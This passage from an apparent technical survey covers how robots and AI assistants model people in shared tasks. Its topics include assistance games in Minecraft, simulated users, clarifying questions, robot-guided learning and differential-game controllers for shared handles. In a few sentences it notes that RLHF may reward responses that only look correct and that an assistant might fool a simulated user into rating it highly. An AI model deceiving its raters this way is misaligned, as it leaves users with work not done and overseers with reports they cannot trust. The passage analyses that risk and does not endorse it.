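Two of the models are utility-based and use no human data. They learn to build the house for reward, one with AlphaZero and the other with PPO plus a bonus for randomness that makes it approximate Boltzmann rationality. Three models use *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to predict a person's next action from what that person can see. One learned from sessions in which people built alone, one from sessions with a helper, and one from both. The last three use piKL, which runs a tree search for reward but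 uses a behaviour-cloning model to suggest actions, so it prefers good actions that a person would plausibly take.

The main measure of accuracy is *cross-entropy*, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each action a person took. A perfect prediction scores 0. A score of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15% for the action the person chose, and a score of 12.23 to about 1 in 200,000.

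| Human model | Cross-entropy for people building alone | House completed after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning, all sessions | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

Giving every action the same probability would score about 10, so the PPO model did worse than random guessing. It builds far faster than people and gives almost no probability to many of the actions they take. More randomness might improve its score but would not by itself reproduce the particular ways people are slow.

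Behaviour cloning predicts single actions best but builds too slowly. A small error leads to a situation that is rare in the recordings, where the next prediction is less reliable, and the errors accumulate. The planning in piKL corrects for this but makes its predictions slightly less accurate. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned piKL, which partly explains why it matches human speed. They tried three balances between reward and imitation. One completed 60% of the house after five minutes, and another 36%. They chose the setting in between because it predicted people fairly well and built at about their speed.

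They then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the PPO and AlphaZero models the worst. Even piKL is a limited model of a partner, because it plans as though the other player will do nothing. The simulated person therefore never plans to teach the assistant, and accounts for its help only through habits copied from the sessions with a helper.

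### Sixteen people and one house each

For the test with real people, Laidlaw and colleagues used the assistant trained with the piKL model based on all sessions. In simulation with that model, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179.

They compared it with an assistant trained by imitation in two stages that resemble the early training of a chat assistant. Without seeing the blueprint, a network first learned to predict the builder's actions in 10,000 simulated sessions. It then learned to imitate the experienced helper from the recorded sessions. In simulation, this assistant built only 2.9% of the house.

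Each of the 16 participants received a different house and built it five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with the imitation-trained assistant, and with a human expert, in an order that varied between participants. They rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5 without knowing which one they had.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness | 90% confidence interval |
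|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained | 1.7 | ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | ± 0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | ± 0.5 |

Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than when building alone, and they were impressed by its ability to learn from corrections. In one session that Laidlaw and colleagues show on video, the assistant builds the stone walls one block too high. The person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helps remove the rest. In other sessions, it digs out a foundation after the person outlines it, or continues a roof while the person works elsewhere.

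The study was small, and a single expert provided the human comparison. Varying the order balanced the effect of practice, but participants still came to know their house unusually well. They also had a blueprint showing exactly what to build, whereas people with a real project often decide as they go along. The imitation-trained assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from, so its low score is weak evidence of how imitation would perform with plentiful data.

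### From blocks to messages

Developers often train chat assistants with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare responses and the assistant learns to produce the kind they prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that people may prefer a response that only looks correct, and that judging single responses gives the assistant little reason to ask a question first. They did not test RLHF in Minecraft, partly because a single action, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge.

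One proposal is to turn a conversation into an assistance game. The actions are messages, and θ is a written task description that the assistant cannot see. One language model plays the user, and another, which has the description, judges at the end whether the assistant completed the task. An assistant that convinced the user it had succeeded without completing the task would still get a low reward.

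The choice of human model also matters when training language model assistants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the resulting assistants on writing tasks. When the simulated user was a language model told to role-play a user, people preferred the trained assistant to the original in only 51% of comparisons. When the simulated user had learned from real users' messages, the figure was 58%. On a separate benchmark, a larger simulator trained on real users' messages produced a better assistant, while a larger role-playing model did not. As in Minecraft, the simulator's general competence was a poor substitute for data on how people behave.

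*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) instead bases the reward on the simulated user's ratings of the assistant. Assistants trained on these ratings did better on a benchmark than those trained on an outside judge's scores. But this gives up the protection that Laidlaw and colleagues wanted from a separate judge, since a user whom the assistant has fooled may rate it highly.

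Existing language models have trouble judging when to ask questions. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, gave 14 models vague requests from a simulated user and checked whether they could pick the intended task out of 15 candidates after asking their questions. On average, they were right 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for office work and 32% for command-line tasks, where the best model reached 61%. People reached 48% in a study of the same setting. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. GPT-5.4 typically committed to a task within about two turns.

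Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, treat the decision whether to ask the user a question as part of an assistance game. Like Laidlaw and colleagues, they fix a model of the user and solve the resulting POMDP. They cannot use AssistanceZero, because wishes expressed in words do not form a grid of locations and block types. Instead, a language model generates several guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. The assistant then simulates the user's answers to a possible question, and asks it only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user.

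Suppose the assistant is 60% sure of what a request means, and a correct response is worth 1. Responding at once is worth 0.6. If asking a question reveals the meaning but reduces the value to the user by 0.1, asking first is worth 0.9. But if the user can correct a wrong response with the same reduction of 0.1, responding at once is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so the assistant should not ask.

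In a simulated household, this method satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's hidden preferences with roughly a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask them, which satisfied 44%. Increasing reasoning effort did not have the same effect on ordinary reasoning models, which asked for less clarification in a separate question-answering test. All the users in these tests were simulated. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) also trains an assistant by hiding parts of a task from it, but evaluates the result with real users, measuring the quality of the work and the burden of answering questions.

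An assistant may also be able to help without inferring θ. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) trains coding assistants to increase the user's *empowerment*, which is their ability to bring about the changes they want. The training needs only existing text, with no human ratings. In a study of 18 people, participants preferred the resulting assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions.

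## Dividing a shared task: partners who learn about each other

In an assistance game, only the robot has to learn what the reward is, but in many shared tasks the person lacks information too. Someone clearing a table with a robot arm may not know that the arm can't lift a full bottle. Each partner may also prefer some parts of the work to others.

The general two-player game of Nikolaidis and colleagues, with separate rewards for the person and the robot, covers these cases. Different assumptions lead to different behaviour:

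| Robot's reward | What the robot knows about the person | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the person's | Has to learn what the person prefers | The robot adapts to the person |
| Its own | Knows how the person reacts to its actions | The robot guides the person |
| Its own | Has to learn how readily the person changes course | Both adapt |

For the first case, Nikolaidis and colleagues use *cross-training*, in which the person and the robot practise in a virtual environment and then swap roles. The robot learns how the person acts before the swap, and afterwards the person shows what they want the robot to do. Cross-training made teams work together more fluently and increased trust in the robot, but complex tasks need many practice rounds. The researchers therefore sorted people into a few types by how they did the task, so that the robot only had to work out a new worker's type.

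### A robot that fails on purpose

The second case can lead to surprising behaviour. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) had people clear two cups and two bottles from a table with a robot arm. The robot can't detect one of the bins and may push it into the bin that holds the cups, knocking the cup bin off the table. The robot also can't lift the farther bottle until someone empties it. The reward is the number of objects in the bins at the end of a round.

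| | Person clears the cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot does nothing** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Robot takes the nearer bottle** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Robot takes both bottles** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Both players want the highest total payoff, but only the robot knows the payoff table. The person starts by clearing only the cups. After seeing a robot action fail, they learn the best response to that action with probability 0.9, but learn nothing about the other rows of the payoff table.

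Suppose there are three rounds. If the robot goes for both bottles every time, the team expects 0 in the first round, 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 in the second and 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 in the third, a total of 7.56. Taking the nearer bottle every time gives 6.78, and doing nothing gives 6. The robot should therefore go for both bottles from the start, even though it knows the first attempt will fail.

An earlier model assumed that people who learn anything learn the whole table. A robot using that model takes the nearer bottle first and then tries for both, expecting a total of 8.56. If people learn only about what they have seen, the plan is worth only 4.6, because the first round gives them no reason to empty the other bottle.

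The experiment had 60 participants. Teams whose robot planned for people to learn one row at a time earned 42% more than teams whose robot planned for them to learn everything. When the experimenter asked participants after each round what they had learned and gave the robot their answers, the difference was 52%. The model slightly overestimated how quickly people learn. After the first failure, 73% of participants knew what to do, compared with the model's 90%, but all did by the third round. In simulations with random payoff tables, the advantage shrank in long tasks because people eventually learned everything.

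Planning such lessons can take a lot of computation, because if the robot has to infer what the person has learned, the number of states is 3 to the power of the number of robot actions. For the case where the robot can observe this directly, Nikolaidis and colleagues prove that once the person has learned the response to some action, the robot should stick with the best action learned so far. The robot therefore does any exploring first, and planning time grows only in proportion to the number of actions times the number of rounds.

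### Giving way to a stubborn partner

In the third case, the robot believes it has a better way to do the task but is unsure whether the person will go along with it. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) studies a person steering a robot arm towards one of two bottles with a joystick. The robot doesn't know the person's *adaptability*, α, which is the probability that they switch to the other bottle when they see the robot heading for it. Otherwise, they insist on their own choice.

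The robot learns α by disagreeing with the person and watching whether they insist or switch. Suppose it first considers the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 equally likely, with an average of 0.5. If the person clearly insists, Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by 1 − α, and the average falls to 0.25. If the person switches, the average rises to 0.75.

The joystick only sends requests, so a robot rewarded only for the task could ignore the person. To prevent this, the researchers gave it a reward of 11 for the better bottle and 10 for the other, minus 0.32 for every step on which it visibly disagreed with the person. Ignoring discounting, three steps of disagreement subtract 0.96 and four subtract 1.28, so a robot that insists for more than three steps loses more than the 1 point it gains from the better bottle. No such penalty is needed when two partners carry a table, because the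 table won't move if they push in opposite directions. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, report that teams were also more effective in tasks of that kind when both partners adapted than when only the robot did.

In the joystick experiment, 51 people each chose a bottle, and the researchers then made the other one the better goal. One robot always went to the better bottle, one followed the person, and an adaptive one used the adaptability model. With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people steered to the better bottle in the last of three trials. With the robot that followed them, only 2 of 17 ever changed goals. People trusted the adaptive robot more than the one that always went to the better bottle (p = 0.01). They did not trust it significantly less than the one that followed them, though a modest difference could easily go undetected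 in groups this small.

These participants gave up very little by switching, since neither bottle mattered to them. The researchers had also told them that the robot "has a mind of its own". People with a stake in the choice may be more stubborn, and with good reason if the robot is wrong about which goal is better, a possibility the model excludes.

### One task, three rewards

Partners who agree about the task may still disagree about who should do what. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023), in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, add up three rewards:

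R = R_task + R_person + R_robot

The players' payoff is the sum of three rewards. The first is for completing the task. The second, R_person, depends on which jobs the person does and how much they like them, and the third depends on which jobs the robot does and how well they suit it. Both players try to maximise the sum, so this is still a common-payoff game. The robot knows everything except R_person.

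The person's behaviour depends on all three rewards, so the robot has to allow for its own when it interprets what the person does. It assumes an optimistic person, who expects it to make the best matching move. If θ is a possible preference, the person takes action a with probability

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β × max over b of R(s, a, b; θ)),

where b is the robot's action.

For example, suppose two partners are unloading glasses and plates, and each takes one kind. The robot gets 3 for plates and 0 for glasses, which it might drop. The person gets 3 for the kind they prefer and 1 for the other. Leaving out the task reward, which is the same either way, the totals are:

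| | Person takes glasses | Person takes plates |
|---|---|---|
| **Person prefers glasses** | 6 | 1 |
| **Person prefers plates** | 4 | 3 |

The person should take the glasses whether or not they prefer them. If β is 1, seeing this raises the robot's probability that the person prefers glasses from 50% to only 58%. A robot that left its own reward out of the calculation would raise it to 88%, because it would ignore the possibility that the person took the glasses to help it.

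In simulated tidying tasks, Zhao and colleagues tested this robot and a version that got a bonus for reaching states where the person's next action could be informative. Robots generally did best with the kind of person their method assumed. The pragmatic robot of Fisac and colleagues outperformed the new robots with simulated people who taught, and the new robots outperformed it with optimistic people. The new robots also did better with people who considered every robot action equally likely, a kind of person neither method assumed. The information bonus reduced reward in the first round and made no significant difference overall.

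Five people then tried four robots for three rounds each. The table shows how much of the best possible reward the teams earned in the last round.

| Robot | Share of best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Expects an optimistic person, with information bonus | 86% |
| Expects an optimistic person, no bonus | 72% |
| Learns one combined reward | 62% |
| Expects a person who teaches | 48% |

With five participants, these differences could be due to chance, but they are consistent with Milli and Dragan's finding that robots gain little from expecting real people to teach.

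The model also leaves out preferences about what the robot does. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a person who doesn't trust a robot with glassware. Their model can only represent this person as someone who likes unloading glasses. The difference would matter if there were a third option, such as leaving the glasses in the dishwasher.

### Scouts that explain themselves

So far, the person has had to guess from the robot's actions what it has learned. In *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* by Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), the robots tell them. A person playing a browser game commands three robot scouts on an unknown map. The scouts have four aims: to save time, investigate possible bombs, explore, and collect resources. The person's mission gives each aim a percentage weight. The scouts don't see these weights and start by assuming 25% for each.

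In each round, every scout proposes a route, and the person accepts or rejects it. The scouts interpret the answers in two steps. First they take them literally, so that accepting a route past a suspected bomb raises the weight on bombs. Then they consider why the person chose this combination of answers over the other seven. They assume that the person wants to correct them and gives feedback m with probability

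P(m) ∝ exp(−β × ‖θ_m − θ*‖²),

where θ* is the true set of weights and θ_m is the estimate that a literal scout would reach after m. The scouts are thus pragmatic robots that stop after one round of reasoning about a teacher.

Yuan and colleagues analysed data from 135 students in three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposed routes. The second also saw a short reason for each, such as saving time. The third saw a fuller explanation of what each scout was giving up and how its estimated weights were changing. They measured alignment with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

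| Group | Agreement between the scouts' ranking and the true one (τ) | Average length of game |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanations | 0.4 | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanations | 0.5 | 32.3 minutes |

If ties are ignored, these scores mean that the scouts ordered about 60%, 70% and 75% of pairs of aims correctly. The two groups with explanations did not differ significantly, so the scouts learned about as much from people who had read one sentence as from people who had read several. Fuller explanations did help people estimate the scouts' current weights. People who saw only proposals did not get better at estimating those weights during the game.

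All the scouts used the same learning rule, so the differences must come from people giving more useful answers when they knew the reasons for a proposal. Because the rule was the same throughout, the experiment can't show whether the second step of interpretation helped. Explanations made no significant difference to trust, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination in the end. The participants were also assigned their weights, and they may find it harder to give consistent feedback about their own values.

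### Steering a person to a revealing choice

Yuan and colleagues' scouts always propose the plan they currently think best. The most informative proposal would often be one they were very unsure about, which could make them look unreliable. A robot can also get better evidence without asking questions, by changing the situation in which the person acts.

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) gives the example of a robot that unlocks doors in a maze while a person walks to a target that only the person knows. The robot commits to a policy first, and the person responds. The robot in effect designs the maze by choosing which doors to open, and a series of different mazes can reveal more about the target than the same maze repeated. The paper shows that the robot can learn the reward efficiently if its policy influences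 the environment enough.

Ghose and colleagues use the same idea within a single task. They look for *critical decision points*, states in which people with different goals would do different things next. For a state s and history H, the score is

M(s, H) = Σ D(π_i, π_j),

where the sum covers every pair of goals, π_i is the distribution of the person's next action under goal i, and D measures how much two distributions differ. A state is a critical decision point if M exceeds a chosen threshold.

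Suppose a person wants either pancakes or muffins, which start with the same batter. The probabilities below are made up, and D is half the sum of the absolute differences.

| State | Next action | Pancakes | Muffins | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Batter not yet mixed** | Fetch flour / fetch eggs | 50% / 50% | 60% / 40% | 0.1 |
| **Batter ready** | Pour into pan / pour into tin | 90% / 10% | 10% / 90% | 0.8 |

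If the robot starts with a 50% probability of pancakes, seeing the person fetch eggs raises it to only 56%, but seeing them pour batter into the pan raises it to 90%. The robot should therefore help to finish the batter, which is useful for both, and leave the pouring to the person.

The planner does this in four steps:

1. It builds a tree of possible futures that alternates between robot actions and likely human responses. In the kitchen, the tree goes four moves deep and follows only the five most likely actions at each point, which gives up to 625 futures.
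2. It gives each future a cost, λ₁ × task cost + λ₂ × informativeness cost. The task cost favours actions that suit many recipes. The informativeness cost favours futures in which the person's choice would tell the robot a lot.
3. It takes the first robot action on the path with the lowest cost.
4. It watches what the person does, updates its belief with Bayes' rule, and plans again.

In simulated cooking, the robot usually made its last wrong guess about the meal around the middle of the task, earlier than with the other methods. A version that ignored the history of actions added 9.46 steps to an average meal, far more than the full method did, because it fetched combinations of items that no recipe needed. Both parts of the cost function were necessary, since the robot kept to general actions for too long and wasted steps with the task cost alone, and was worse at guessing the meal with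 the informativeness cost alone.

The method also works against an opponent. In a game of hide-and-seek, a seeker robot knows the routes that a hider might follow, but not which one the hider has chosen. The seeker shows itself so that the hider flees towards a critical decision point, then moves out of sight. The hider thinks the danger has passed and returns to its route, which reveals its choice to the seeker. In simulation, this seeker caught the hider faster than two other seekers in all four environments. With physical robots, it took 27 steps on average, while a seeker that explored at random took 39 more steps and one that chased the hider took 24 more.

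However, the hiders were not very cunning. The simulated ones made a fixed evasive move whenever they saw the seeker, and a researcher drove the physical one along assigned routes. A person who understood the trick could wait, or take a false turn at the decision point. The planner cannot counter this because it treats the hider's possible routes as fixed and does not solve for an equilibrium.

### What steering costs

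In a shared task, reaching a revealing state may require a detour. Suppose that in the pancake example the detour takes one extra step, and starting on the wrong dish wastes four. A robot that is 50% sure of the dish expects to lose two steps by guessing. After seeing the person pour, it would be wrong only 10% of the time and expect to lose 0.4 steps, so the detour saves more than the one step it takes. A robot that is already 80% sure expects to lose only 0.8 steps by guessing, so the detour would save 0.4 steps and isn't worth taking. The detour is worthwhile only if the robot is less than 65% sure. The score M is the same however sure the robot is, so it isn't enough to decide whether to take the detour. The balance between the task and information depends on their weights, which Ghose and colleagues set by trial to 1 and 10.

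Counting steps also misses part of the burden on the person, because every step counts equally, whoever does it. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, the count includes the task reward but not the person's own reward. When the robot does the general work, such as fetching spoons and water, it pushes the person towards the specific work. Someone who would rather fetch ingredients than season the stew then gives up the part of the job they like in exchange for the robot's knowledge.

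The person can do little to refuse, because neither player can wait in this version of the game. In Fisac and colleagues' kitchen, a cook could wait to tell the robot that it had the wrong meal. Ghose and colleagues also assume that people make no mistakes and never change their minds. They didn't ask anyone how it felt to be steered.

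## Moving a handle together: a differential game between hand and robot

When a person and a robot arm hold the same handle, they push at the same time, and the handle moves according to the sum of their forces. Unlike a cook and a kitchen robot taking turns, neither can see the other's finished action before choosing its own. Engineers designing such robots for rehabilitation, factory work or shared driving usually describe each partner by a rule that turns the current error into a force. Jarrassé, Charalambous and Burdet (2012), in *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors*, treat this contact as a differential game in which a cost function expresses each partner's aims.

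### Linear motion and quadratic costs

The standard model is the *linear-quadratic differential game*. Its state x records how far the handle is from the target and how fast it is moving. The motion is linear:

dx/dt = Ax + B(u_h + u_r)

Here u_h is the person's force and u_r is the robot's. The matrix A describes how the handle moves when nobody pushes it, and B describes how a force changes its speed. Each player i has a quadratic cost:

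J_i = ∫ (xᵀQ_i x + u_iᵀR_i u_i) dt

Q_i is the player's weight on error and R_i the weight on effort. The game is general-sum even if both players want the handle in the same place, because each would prefer the other to do the pushing.

If one player's force is proportional to the state, the other's best response is too. A strategy is then just a matrix of *feedback gains*, K_i, with u_i = −K_i x. A high gain means a strong push for a given error. At a Nash equilibrium, K_i = R_i⁻¹BᵀP_i, where P_h solves

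(A − BK_r)ᵀP_h + P_h(A − BK_r) − P_hBR_h⁻¹BᵀP_h + Q_h = 0

and P_r solves the same equation with h and r swapped. These are *coupled Riccati equations*. Each is the standard equation for a single controller, except that the partner's gain has changed the motion to be controlled. Since K_r depends on P_r and K_h on P_h, a computer has to solve the two together.

### A handle on a line

The equations become simple if x is a single number, the distance to the target, and the forces set the handle's velocity directly, so that dx/dt = u_h + u_r. Let each player's cost be 3x² + u² per second, where u is that player's own force. The Riccati equations reduce to

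k_h² + 2k_hk_r = 3 and k_r² + 2k_hk_r = 3,

and the equilibrium gains are 1 and 1. A team that minimised the sum of the two costs would push harder:

| | Each player's gain | Error cost per player | Effort cost per player | Total for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2 |
| **Team** | 1.73 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1.73 |

The costs are for a handle that starts at x = 1. At the equilibrium, each player ignores how their own pushing benefits the other, so both push too little.

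If the robot knows the person's gain, its best response is

k_r = −k_h + √(k_h² + 3).

This is 1.30 if the person's gain is 0.5, and 0.65 if it is 2. The robot does more when its partner is weaker, even though its cost function stays the same.

The players can reach the equilibrium without solving the coupled equations. Suppose the person starts with a gain of 2 and the players take turns adopting their best responses. The robot moves to 0.65, the person to 1.20, the robot to 0.91, the person to 1.05, and both approach 1. This works only if the person also plays best responses and the robot can find out the person's gain.

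### Inferring a gain from the motion

*Differential game theory for versatile physical human–robot interaction* (Li, Carboni and colleagues, 2019) combines a game controller with an *observer*, a program that compares a model's predictions with actual results in order to estimate something it cannot measure. According to a commentary on the work, *Ask this robot for a helping hand* (Drnach and Ting, 2019), the robot uses the difference between its expected and actual motion to estimate how the person turns errors into force, then changes its own strategy.

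Suppose the robot in the scalar game estimates the person's gain at 0.5, when it is really 2. The robot plays its best response, a gain of 1.30. At x = 1, it expects the handle to move towards the target at a speed of 0.5 + 1.30 = 1.80, but the handle moves at 2 + 1.30 = 3.30. The extra speed of 1.50 must come from the person, so the robot raises its estimate. As the estimate approaches 2, the robot lowers its own gain towards 0.65.

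Musić and Hirche (2020), in *Haptic Shared Control for Human-Robot Collaboration*, extend this observer to tasks with a moving target and give explicit update equations. In the scalar game with a fixed target, their rule amounts to

dk̂_h/dt = η × (x̂ − x) × x,

where k̂_h is the estimated gain, x̂ is the predicted position and η is a learning rate. If the handle is closer to the target than predicted, the estimated gain rises. When x is zero, the estimate stops changing, because a handle at rest on its target gives no information about how hard the person would push to correct an error. Musić and Hirche therefore need a target that keeps moving in a sufficiently varied way. In their simulation, it follows a sum of sine waves with twice as many frequencies as there are unknown parameters.

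The robot's uncertainty is much narrower here than in the kitchen. It usually knows the target or estimates it separately, but doesn't know the person's control gain or the cost weights behind that gain. Most of these controllers also keep a single best estimate and assign no probability to the alternatives.

### Help, coaching and competition

In Li and colleagues' experiments, a person holds a handle at the end of a robot arm and moves it to a given point on a plane. Drnach and Ting write that earlier robots for such tasks either overpowered the person to reduce the error, which could cause injury, or gave way easily and let the error grow. Li and colleagues' robot can help, coach or compete, depending on how its cost function treats error.

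The table shows how in the scalar game, with the person's weight on error fixed at 3, the robot's weight varying, and both players at the equilibrium.

| Robot's weight on error | Robot's gain | Person's gain | Sum of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.31 | 0.58 | 2.89 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.45 | 1.76 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 2.02 | 1.75 |

With a weight of 8, the robot provides most of the effort. With a weight of 1, it tolerates some error, so the person has to make more effort. With a negative weight, it benefits from error and pushes the handle away from the target, as an opponent would. A person working alone would use a gain of 1.73. The handle therefore reaches the target at least as fast in every row as it would without the robot, provided the person can adjust in this way.

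For rehabilitation, the top row may be the worst, because a patient who gets a lot of help has less reason to try. Drnach and Ting point out that giving less help than needed can keep people engaged and prevent slacking. Solé Ariza (2019), in *Simulation of interactive motor behaviours in game theory framework for upper-limb rehabilitation*, simulates Li and colleagues' approach for a stroke patient, with different error weights for assistance, reduced assistance and competition.

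Li and colleagues simulated one person whose strategy changes slowly, as if regaining strength, and another whose strategy varies a great deal, as it may after an injury. The robot adapted to both. In experiments with people, it gave more help when a user was too weak to complete the reach, and automatically moved from assistance to competition as the user improved. Li and colleagues report that the interaction was stable and that the partners completed the task with minimum effort. According to Drnach and Ting, however, the people it helped were healthy, so these results do not show that the robot speeds up a patient's recovery.

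### Which cost does the person minimise?

Musić and Hirche doubt the human model behind this controller, arguing that studies of how people reach for things do not support the cost function Li and colleagues assumed. One well-known study found that people minimise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Musić and Hirche conclude that it is still unclear whether people play a Nash equilibrium in such tasks.

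They assume instead that the person minimises a combination of tracking error and effort, an assumption supported by movement experiments. Their robot minimises the tracking error, its own effort and the person's effort. In the scalar game, adding the person's effort to the robot's objective raises the robot's gain from 1 to 1.25 and lowers the person's from 1 to 0.89.

Musić and Hirche tested this with a person who used a haptic device, a handle that can push back, to follow a moving target in a virtual environment for a minute. The person tracked the target more accurately with the robot's help than alone. The estimates were sensitive to noise, so the researchers had to reduce the learning rate from 10,000 in the simulation to 10 in the experiment with the robot's help.

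The robot's gains settled at constant values, which Musić and Hirche take as a sign that the players had found an equilibrium, but this is weak evidence. Suppose a person in the scalar game always uses a gain of 2, whatever the robot does. The robot's gain settles at 0.65, and both gains stay constant. An observer who doesn't know the person's cost can always explain this as an equilibrium, because a gain of 2 is the best response to 0.65 for someone whose weight on error is 6.58. A better test would be to switch the robot off. Someone with that weight should then raise their gain to 2.57, while a person with a fixed habit would stay at 2. The next section describes experiments with pairs of people that address this question.

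The same calculation shows why it is hard to infer a person's cost from their gain. A person whose gain is 1 has a weight on error of 3 if the robot's gain is also 1, but only 1 if the robot does nothing. Varga (2024), in *Toward Adaptive Cooperation*, compares the problem to the chicken and the egg. Engineers need the person's cost function to design the robot's, but the person's may change in response to the robot. An experiment that Musić and Hirche cite found such a change when people switched from manual to shared control.

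Varga's solution is to repeat three steps while the task is under way:

1. Estimate both players' gains from recent measurements, giving older ones less weight.
2. Find the cost weights that come closest to making these gains an equilibrium, using the coupled Riccati equations.
3. Choose new cost weights for the robot so that the resulting equilibrium best meets an overall goal set by the designer.

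The main setting is how quickly old measurements lose their influence. If this is too slow, the robot misses changes in the person, and if it is too fast, the estimate may never settle. Varga simulated a road-maintenance vehicle on which a person controls an arm while the automation steers. Halfway through the simulation, the person's largest error weight dropped from 50 to 0.5, which lowered the corresponding gain from 3.16 to 0.72. A robot that kept its original estimate of that gain would then be using a value more than four times too high. Varga also ran the method in real time with people.

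### Partners with different targets

Two people carrying a large panel may want to put it down in slightly different places, and so may a person and a robot. Franceschi, Beschi and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling and analysis of pHRI with Differential Game Theory*, compare two ways to handle this. (The abbreviation stands for physical human-robot interaction.) In the non-cooperative game, each player minimises their own cost. In the cooperative game, they agree to minimise a weighted sum,

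J = αJ_h + (1 − α)J_r,

where α sets how much the person's cost counts. The agreement also gives them a shared target between their own two. If the person wants the handle at 1 metre and the robot at 0.5 metres, and both put the same weight on error, the shared target is at 0.95 metres for α = 0.9 and at 0.6 metres for α = 0.2.

In the non-cooperative game, players with equal gains would hold this handle at 0.75 metres and keep pulling in opposite directions. Neither benefits from relaxing alone, because the handle would then move towards the other's target. In the cooperative game, both stop pulling once they reach the shared target.

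Cooperation can still leave the person worse off. In the simulations, the person's cost function was lower under the cooperative solution than under the non-cooperative one only when α was above about 0.6. At low values of α, the cooperative solution has the person help move the handle to a place that mainly suits the robot. Franceschi and colleagues therefore suggest cooperation when the person leads and the non-cooperative game when the robot leads.

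They then tested the controllers on a real robot arm. With the cooperative controller, the motion was smoother and the person's measured force was closest to the model's prediction. The non-cooperative robot's constant pulling caused oscillations because people didn't behave exactly as modelled. However, the robot knew the participants' target, and the participants had trained with the controllers and knew α. Because they had been taught that the robot would cooperate and how much weight their own cost carried, they were presumably more likely than new users to fit the cooperative model.

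### Who leads, and when

A robot carrying a panel may need to lead for part of the journey and follow for the rest. *Role arbitration* is the mechanism that decides which partner leads. *Human–Robot Role Arbitration via Differential Game Theory* (Franceschi, Pedrocchi and Beschi, 2023) arbitrates roles by changing α during the task. The value of α depends on how close the arm is to an obstacle, the edge of its workspace, the final target, and a position in which it would lose the ability to move in some direction. The rules for setting α use *fuzzy logic*, in which terms such as "near" and "far" can be partly true, so α changes gradually.

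When α is above 0.5, the person leads and the robot plays the cooperative game. Below 0.5, the robot plays the non-cooperative game and pulls the handle back towards its planned path. The designer sets the rules for choosing between the games, and the chosen game determines how hard each partner should push.

Five people tried this controller and two standard ones. Under *manual guidance*, the robot follows the person's hand. Under *impedance control*, it acts like a spring that pulls the handle back to a planned path.

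| Task | Manual guidance | Impedance control | Role arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Avoid an obstacle only the robot knows about** | Collided | Almost always avoided it | Almost always avoided it |
| **Avoid an obstacle only the person knows about** | Avoided it, but two people overextended the arm and triggered an emergency stop | Avoided it, but sometimes left the safe workspace | Avoided it and stayed within the workspace best |
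| **Make an extra stop only the person knows about** | Reached it precisely | Could not reach it | Reached it precisely |

Each standard controller failed when the partner it favoured lacked the relevant information. Role arbitration did well in all three tasks because the robot led near the hazards it knew about and followed elsewhere. It also required less force from the person than impedance control did.

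The researchers asked participants to let the robot lead whenever they felt it taking over, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if the person resists, for instance because they see an obstacle the robot has missed. The controller also used the same average human cost weights for everyone. Franceschi and colleagues justify this by arguing that α affects the outcome far more than realistic differences between people do.

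### A person who plans only a short way ahead

The equations so far assume that both players add up costs over an unlimited future, but people moving an arm probably plan over a much shorter time. Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2025) build this shorter horizon into their controller in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*. *Model predictive control* means planning a short way ahead, carrying out the start of the plan, and then planning again. Their version solves a game at each step, so it predicts the person's control over the same limited horizon.

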